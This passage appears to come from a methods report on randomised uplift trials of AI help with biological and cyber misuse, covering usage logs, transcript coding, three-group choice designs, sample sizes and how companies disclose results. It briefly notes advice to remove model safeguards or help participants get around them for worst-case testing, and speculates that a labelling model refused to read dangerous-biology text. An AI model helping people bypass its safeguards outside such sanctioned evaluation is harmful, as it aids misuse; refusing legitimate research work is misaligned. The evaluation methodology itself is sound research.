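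The 2018 estimate is weak evidence that adjustment removed most of the gap, because its interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2 points, which includes the unadjusted gap of 9.6. The 2016 result is better evidence. Both analyses had 2,787 men and dozens of measurements on each. An uplift study with 77 people in its AI group can also record a lot about each person, but adjustment is unlikely to give a precise answer with so few people. Researchers who want to try it should at least ask participants at every session whether they are stuck, because the logs won't reliably show this.

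### What logs are good at finding

Logs are much more useful for describing what happened than for estimating the effect of heavier use. For example, a record that the model gave someone the wrong DNA sequence is evidence about the model, regardless of what kind of person asked.

Usage logs can reveal contamination, as the minute-by-minute drafts did in the Argentine writing trial. But a log of model calls records only use on the researchers' own system. Zhang and colleagues tracked all calls on their platform but could not rule out that control participants used a model elsewhere. They considered it unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers.

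Researchers can also count refusals in the logs and see what each person did next, for example whether they rephrased the request, switched models or went back to a search engine. If many people gave up after a refusal, low use reflects the safeguards as well as the participants. If the logs record the model's version and date, researchers can also check whether a mid-trial update changed the answers.

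Finding the questions that participants didn't ask takes more preparation, because researchers must first list the decisions a task requires and then check the transcripts for each one. In the Active Site trial's DNA task, participants had to choose which of 17 supplied pieces of DNA to join. A reader could mark whether each participant asked a model about this choice, whether they gave it the sequences, and whether the answer was right. Someone who never asked needs different help from someone who asked and got a wrong answer, but both appear in the results as failures.

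### Coding transcripts without knowing the result

To count things like bad advice or misplaced trust, a person or a model has to read the text and label it. A labeller who knows that a participant failed will tend to find mistakes in the conversation, so labellers should not know the outcome. When both groups produce text, it is also worth hiding which group each participant was in, though this often fails because participants mention the chatbot they used.

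In the Scale AI study, Zhang and colleagues use one of the most detailed schemes so far. It covers 28 behaviours, with 21 yes-or-no codes and seven numerical measures such as word count and number of sources. They applied it mainly to what participants wrote about their work, not to their conversations with the models. A language model assigned the codes without being told the condition, following a codebook that defines each code and gives examples and exclusions. To count as verifying a model's output, for instance, a participant had to say explicitly that they had checked it, and expressing doubt was not enough.

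Their error checks are mostly statistical. They dropped any question with fewer than ten responses or fewer than five contributors, and corrected for testing the same measure on several sets of problems. They don't report comparing the model's labels with a human reader's, though some of the results suggest that this was needed.

The clearest warning sign is the code "LLM refusal", which appears for 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without, who had no model to refuse them. The codebook doesn't define the code, but it may record cases where the labelling model refused to read text about dangerous biology. If so, it marks missing data rather than participants' behaviour.

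The results for feeling overwhelmed are also odd. The statistical model estimates that access to AI raised this by 39.5 percentage points, but in the simple counts, 10% of participants with AI expressed it at least once, compared with 21% of those without. The two figures measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using the simple counts to compare conditions. Still, when an adjustment reverses the direction of a result, someone should read the underlying responses.

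Some of the estimated 38.6-point rise in frustration probably comes from the wording of the questions. After each task, people with AI were asked to describe times when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", while the control group was asked about roadblocks.

A human check need not be large. Two people could independently label the same 100 transcripts and compare their labels for each code separately, because simple percentage agreement is misleading for rare events. If each person marks six transcripts as containing a refusal and only one of these is marked by both, they still agree on 90 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

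### What to disclose, and the limits of privacy

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that uplift studies often leave out details such as the model version, the interface and how researchers monitored compliance. It also points out that outsiders cannot inspect most commercial models, so reproducing a study depends on its logs, prompts and settings. A report on a trial with optional AI use should give at least:

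- the exact instructions on AI use, with any training or payment linked to it
- the models and versions available, and the dates of any changes
- what the logs covered and what they missed
- take-up by more than one definition, including any use at all, and how use varied between people
- AI use found in the control group, and how the researchers looked for it
- how often models refused, and how often people followed right and wrong advice
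- which measures and thresholds the researchers chose before seeing the results
- the codebook, who or what applied it, and how well independent readers agreed

Full logs would let readers check most of this themselves, but researchers often can't publish them. Monitoring software can record private information, and removing a name doesn't always make a long conversation anonymous. Hong and colleagues gave participants invented names such as "Wise Wolf", and Zhang and colleagues told theirs to keep identifying details out of their notes. Transcripts from a biology or hacking study may also contain advice that would help an attacker. Even harmless transcripts can reveal test questions that the researchers want to reuse.

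Knowing that someone will read their prompts may also discourage people from asking questions that make them look foolish, which are often the ones a novice most needs to ask.

As a compromise, researchers can publish the counts, the codebook and the analysis code, and let a few outside researchers read the transcripts under an agreement. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial depended on access to the conversations and notebooks. Before the trial starts, researchers should ask participants for permission to share these records, because they may not be able to reach everyone afterwards.

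## Study designs that separate access, use and skill

Usage logs record what participants did with a model, but they can't show what non-users would have gained from it. To learn that, researchers have to randomly choose some of the non-users and get them to use the model.

An ordinary two-group trial can partly separate the effects of access, use and skill. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some of Alibaba's customer service agents got an assistant that drafts replies. Of these agents, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. The researchers estimated the effects of access and use separately. The estimate for use gives more weight to heavier users, who tended to be newer to the job and to have lower customer ratings. It can't measure how the assistant would have affected the 17.9% who never used it.

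### Adding a group that chooses

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed a design for political science that keeps the usual treatment and control groups and adds a third group whose members choose their own condition. Medical researchers call such designs patient-preference trials. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, traces the idea to a 1989 paper by Rücker.

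An uplift study could randomly assign participants to work without AI, to use the model, or to choose whether to use it. Suppose 10% succeed without AI, 24% under mandated use, and 16% under free choice, where half the group picks the model. Because assignment is random, about half the people in the other two groups would also have picked the model if given the choice. These people are referred to here as choosers, and the rest as non-choosers.

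Non-choosers work without AI in both the no-AI group and the free-choice group, so they do equally well in both. The 6-point difference between those groups must come from the choosers. They make up half the group, so their average gain is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 points.

Choosers, for their part, use the model in both the free-choice group and the mandated group. The 8-point difference there must come from the non-choosers, whose average gain is 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points. In general:

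effect on choosers = (free choice − no AI) ÷ share choosing AI

effect on non-choosers = (mandated use − free choice) ÷ share not choosing AI

The first formula gives the complier effect, and the second comes from rearranging the identity that links optional and mandated effects. As a check, the average of 12 and 16 is 14, which equals the difference between mandated use and no AI.

Researchers can also see how often choosers and non-choosers succeeded within the free-choice group. If 20% of the choosers and 12% of the non-choosers succeeded, researchers can calculate the other two success rates.

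| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 8% | 20% | +12 points |
| Non-choosers | 12% | 28% | +16 points |

In this example, the people who declined to use the model were more capable and would have gained more from it. A two-group trial with optional use would have measured an effect of 6 points but would not have revealed either difference.

### What the design assumes

Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, derive the same two formulas and state the assumption behind them. Using the model must have the same effect on a person whether she chose to use it or the researchers assigned her to, and the same must be true of working without it.

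Medical evidence gives reason to doubt this. *Taking a chance* describes a weight-loss trial in which patients' preferences affected their weight loss and their cholesterol, glucose and insulin levels. Patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if they wanted it.

A small violation causes large errors in the estimates. Suppose the freedom to choose improves people's mood, which raises the free-choice group's success rate from 14% to 16%. The true gains are then 8 points for choosers and 20 for non-choosers, but the formulas still give 12 and 16. Dividing by one half doubles the 2-point error, so the formulas overstate the choosers' gain by 4 points and understate the non-choosers' gain by the same amount.

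In an AI trial the assumption can also fail because the two groups use the model differently. Someone who chooses the model may consult it twice, when she is stuck, while someone under a mandate must consult it on every task. Researchers could offer the choice once, at the start, and then require everyone who chooses the model to follow the same rule as the mandated group. That makes the comparison fair but less realistic, since real users can change their minds halfway through.

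The results also depend on the alternative to AI. Srinivasan points out that a more attractive control condition draws more people away from the treatment, which can reverse the conclusions. If the control condition in a hacking study included ready-made tools, more participants would turn down the model, and the "non-choosers" would be a different group.

When participants have more than two options, such as a chatbot, an agent or neither, the formulas no longer give a single answer. Knox and colleagues propose asking everyone for their preference before randomising, which lets researchers calculate a range of possible answers. They warn against relying on stated preferences alone, because people often don't do what they said they would.

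### The price in participants

Separating the two effects takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point effect of mandated use, a two-group trial needs about 110 people per group. Detecting the 6-point difference used to estimate the choosers' gain takes about 490 per group. Showing that non-choosers gain more than choosers (16 points against 12) would take about 16,000.

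Gaines and Kuklinski studied how political attack ads affected ratings of Barack Obama and John McCain among 233 Democrats and 207 Republicans. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the guide to a software package, reruns their analysis. Among Democrats, the ad lowered McCain's rating by an estimated 3.5 points on average (standard error 4.7) and by an estimated 10.0 points for those who would choose to watch it (standard error 9.7). Across the four analyses, the standard errors for people who would choose to watch were two to two and a half times those for the average effect, and none of the effects was distinguishable from zero.

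Srinivasan proposes another method and calculates that it needs a third as much data to compare two types of people. Before randomising, researchers ask each participant for the smallest payment they would accept to take the treatment. They compare the answer with a randomly drawn offer, which makes it in the participant's interest to answer truthfully. They then run an ordinary two-group experiment and see how the effect varies with the payment people named. But anyone who asks for more than the offer has to leave the experiment. In an AI trial, those would be the people most averse to using the model, and mandated-use trials are partly meant to study them.

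Researchers can also let everyone choose and then overrule some participants at random. *Choosing Challenge*, a registered experiment on people's use of an AI adviser, gives participants their preferred option 75% of the time and the alternative 25% of the time. Its options also differ in difficulty and length, but the same design would work if they differed only in whether participants had AI. A random quarter of the people who picked the model would go without it, so researchers could directly compare them with those who picked it and got it. In the example above, with 300 people, the margin of error on the choosers' gain would be about 11 points, against 19 in the three-group trial. The weakness is that being refused their choice may affect how hard some participants work.

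### AI trials that come close

No published AI trial appears to have randomised people among no AI, mandated use and free choice. Several have tested parts of the design.

The study that comes closest to separating access, use and skill is the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), a decision-making experiment with a final sample of 3,793 British and American adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to no language model, a model they could click to open, a model already on display, or a displayed model that also encouraged reflection. These conditions varied how easy the model was to use, but none required participants to use it.

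*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports one experiment in which participants could request AI advice and another, with 853 people, in which the advice appeared automatically. Because these were separate experiments, differences in their results could come from the participants as well as from how the advice was provided. Showing the advice automatically gave people the chance to read it but didn't ensure that they did.

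*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomised permission to use language models among reviewers for a large machine-learning conference. It assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy and 912 to a permissive one, and included only people who had said they would accept either. This respected reviewers' preferences but left out everyone with a strong one. Knox and colleagues criticise medical trials of this kind because the results apply only to people who don't much mind which treatment they get.

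*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) comes closest to a strict mandate. One group studied a technical subject for at least three hours a day over three days using only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except language models. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing sources such as textbooks and videos with AI, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

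### Raising use without a choice group

Researchers who can't afford three groups have several ways to increase use or skill in a two-group trial, all of them imperfect.

*Randomised encouragement* lets everyone choose whether to use the model but urges a randomly selected group to use it. This is the least intrusive method, but it usually has the least statistical power. If encouragement raises use from 50% to 70% in the example, and the extra users gain 16 points each, the average rises by only 3.2 points. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 people per group. The result applies only to people whom encouragement persuades to use the model, and it is valid only if encouragement doesn't also make people work harder.

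A minimum-use rule is easy to enforce but easy to satisfy without getting any help. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants in the AI groups had to use a writing assistant at least once but could ignore everything it produced. If half the non-choosers in the example sent one prompt just to comply and gained nothing, success under mandated use would fall from 24% to 20%, and the estimated gain for non-choosers would halve from 16 points to 8. A stricter minimum would take more of participants' time, because they have to read, judge and revise what the model produces. A better rule would require participants to give the model the full problem and record whether its answer changed their plan.

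*Payment for results* gives people a reason to find out whether the model helps. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an hourly wage with bonuses for reaching milestones, because real threats often involve highly motivated people. But bonuses can reduce AI use. In the experiment where participants had to request AI advice, they requested it substantially less often when money was at stake. That may have been wise, since the study included wrong advice. Paskov and colleagues note that bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Paying people per prompt would avoid the drop in AI use, but it would encourage useless prompts.

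*Longer training* addresses skill as well as willingness, but it can teach the subject along with the tool. If only the AI group gets lessons that use biology examples, part of its advantage may come from knowing more biology. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest training both groups. Exposure alone can also affect later use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who first had to prompt an AI were more likely than a control group to use one on later tasks where it was optional. A short compulsory phase could therefore make first-time users more like regular users before the measured part of a trial begins. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't treat the two phases as independent if the same people go through mandated use first and free choice second.

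*A skilled operator* can do the prompting for a novice. This removes clumsy prompting, but the operator may recognise a bad answer or suggest a better plan, and researchers would then count that help as part of the model's effect. Giving the control group an equally skilled operator who has only a search engine would solve part of this problem. With only two or three operators, the results would still depend partly on who they were.

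*Running the model alone* is cheap and shows whether it can do the task without a user. The cyber and medical trials showed that the model's score can be far higher than what people achieve with the same model. The test also leaves out any physical work.

These methods are more informative in combination.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Free choice minus no AI | Effect of access |
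| Mandated use minus free choice | Gain to non-choosers, multiplied by their share |
| Mandated use with training minus mandated use without | Effect of skill, plus any subject knowledge the training passed on |
| Model alone minus mandated use with training | What trained users still lose, or add if the result is negative |

Other AI experiments have tested training separately from access or use. After sending his emails encouraging students to use the chatbot, Gallegos ran a second randomised experiment, before the final exam, on guidance about how to learn with it. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,000 students by Bocconi University researchers. Access to ChatGPT and an exercise in causal reasoning improved the students' work in different ways. The exercise taught thinking rather than prompting, but the same design would suit lessons in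 AI use.

All these groups are affordable for a task on a screen, but mostly not in a laboratory. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million with 153 people, and three groups of 490 would require nearly ten times as many people. With a budget for only two groups, a laboratory trial about worst-case risk should compare no AI with mandated AI use after training. Cheaper studies can test who would choose to use AI.

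### What practitioners advise

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in mid-2025 who had worked on studies with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed concerned worst-case misuse. One interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice "because they just don't know how to use the tool", but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

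It is therefore risky to use a result for today's users to forecast what people could do a few years after a release. Another interviewee wanted researchers to make clear whether a study addresses today's users or those later ones.

To deal with uneven skill, the interviewees suggested measuring it before the trial, recruiting by it, balancing the groups on it, training participants, or adjusting for it afterwards. Measuring it first is the most useful because the other steps depend on it. Adjustment is the weakest because it can describe differences between skilled and unskilled users only if the trial recruited both.

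*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends measuring AI literacy before randomisation. To monitor compliance, it recommends tracking use objectively, through activity logs or screen recordings, recording partial compliance, and checking whether the groups broke their rules at different rates. An appendix recommends reporting the effect of assignment separately from the effect on actual users. The paper also advises researchers to list likely failures in advance, including participants not adopting the tool, and to say how they would detect them.

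It also recommends a significance threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false positives. This threshold fits misuse research badly. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting the same effect takes about 70% more people, which raises the 490 per group above to about 830. A trial that can't recruit that many will miss more real dangers. When a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, researchers have a good case for using the ordinary threshold, or for reporting the range of effects the data allow without a threshold.

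The appendix to McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard gives the most direct advice on maximum capability. Besides training, it suggests removing the model's safeguards or helping participants get around them, and testing any special interface beforehand. It also notes that giving participants several models may not suit a company that needs to assess only its own.

### How companies report their trials

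Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues say such trials can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method. Paskov and colleagues cite the report as an example of published results that omit important details for safety reasons.

Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of the tasks and the best answers could help an attacker. But an attacker would gain nothing from knowing whether participants had to use Claude, how many did, how long they worked and what training they had, and readers need all of this to interpret the result. OpenAI's 2024 report did state its rule on AI use.

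One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the reports companies publish with new models, often make it hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were unlikely ever to be made public. Despite repeated requests, only one industry representative agreed to an interview.

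Missing details matter most when a company's rule for adding safeguards depends on a number. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample disclosures to show good practice, and one of them lists five warning signs, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. One sign is a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices. If a model adds 40 points for its users but only 60% of participants take it up, an optional-use trial would measure a gain of only 24 points, which is below the threshold. The sample disclosure doesn't specify whether participants had to use the model.

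When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its report. The statement could confirm, for instance, that participants used the model on most of the tasks where it could have helped.

### Fitting the design to the decision

To forecast harm over the next year, an analyst needs to estimate the effect of using the released model, with its safeguards on, for people with ordinary present-day skills, and separately how many hostile actors would use it. The three-group trial shows how much the forecast depends on who those users are. If 20% of attackers would use the model, the example implies an average gain of 2.4 points if those users resemble choosers and 3.2 if they resemble non-choosers. At 80% adoption, the figures are 9.6 and 12.8. The adoption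 estimate affects the forecast far more here than which group the users resemble, so money might be better spent on studying attackers than on a bigger trial.

A company deciding what safeguards a model needs has to know what people could do with the model if it had none. For the trial, it should switch the safeguards off, require participants to use the model, train them and pay them for success. It should then consider both the estimate and the upper end of its confidence interval. With 100 people per group, the 14-point effect of mandated use in the example has an interval of about 4 to 24 points, so a company with a limit of 20 points could not rule out that the true effect exceeds it.

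A model needs the most demanding test if its weights will be released, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. STREAM asks developers to predict how much a model's performance will improve with better techniques over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the weights. A trial can inform that prediction if it includes experienced AI users, the best available agent software and versions of the model with further training, and runs long enough to show whether participants are still improving when it ends.

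The developer must also decide what the control group gets. If strong open models are already available, giving one to the control group shows what the new release adds. But if each of five releases adds 4 points over the previous one, every trial will show a small effect even though the total is 20 points. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A second control group with no AI would let the developer measure the total.
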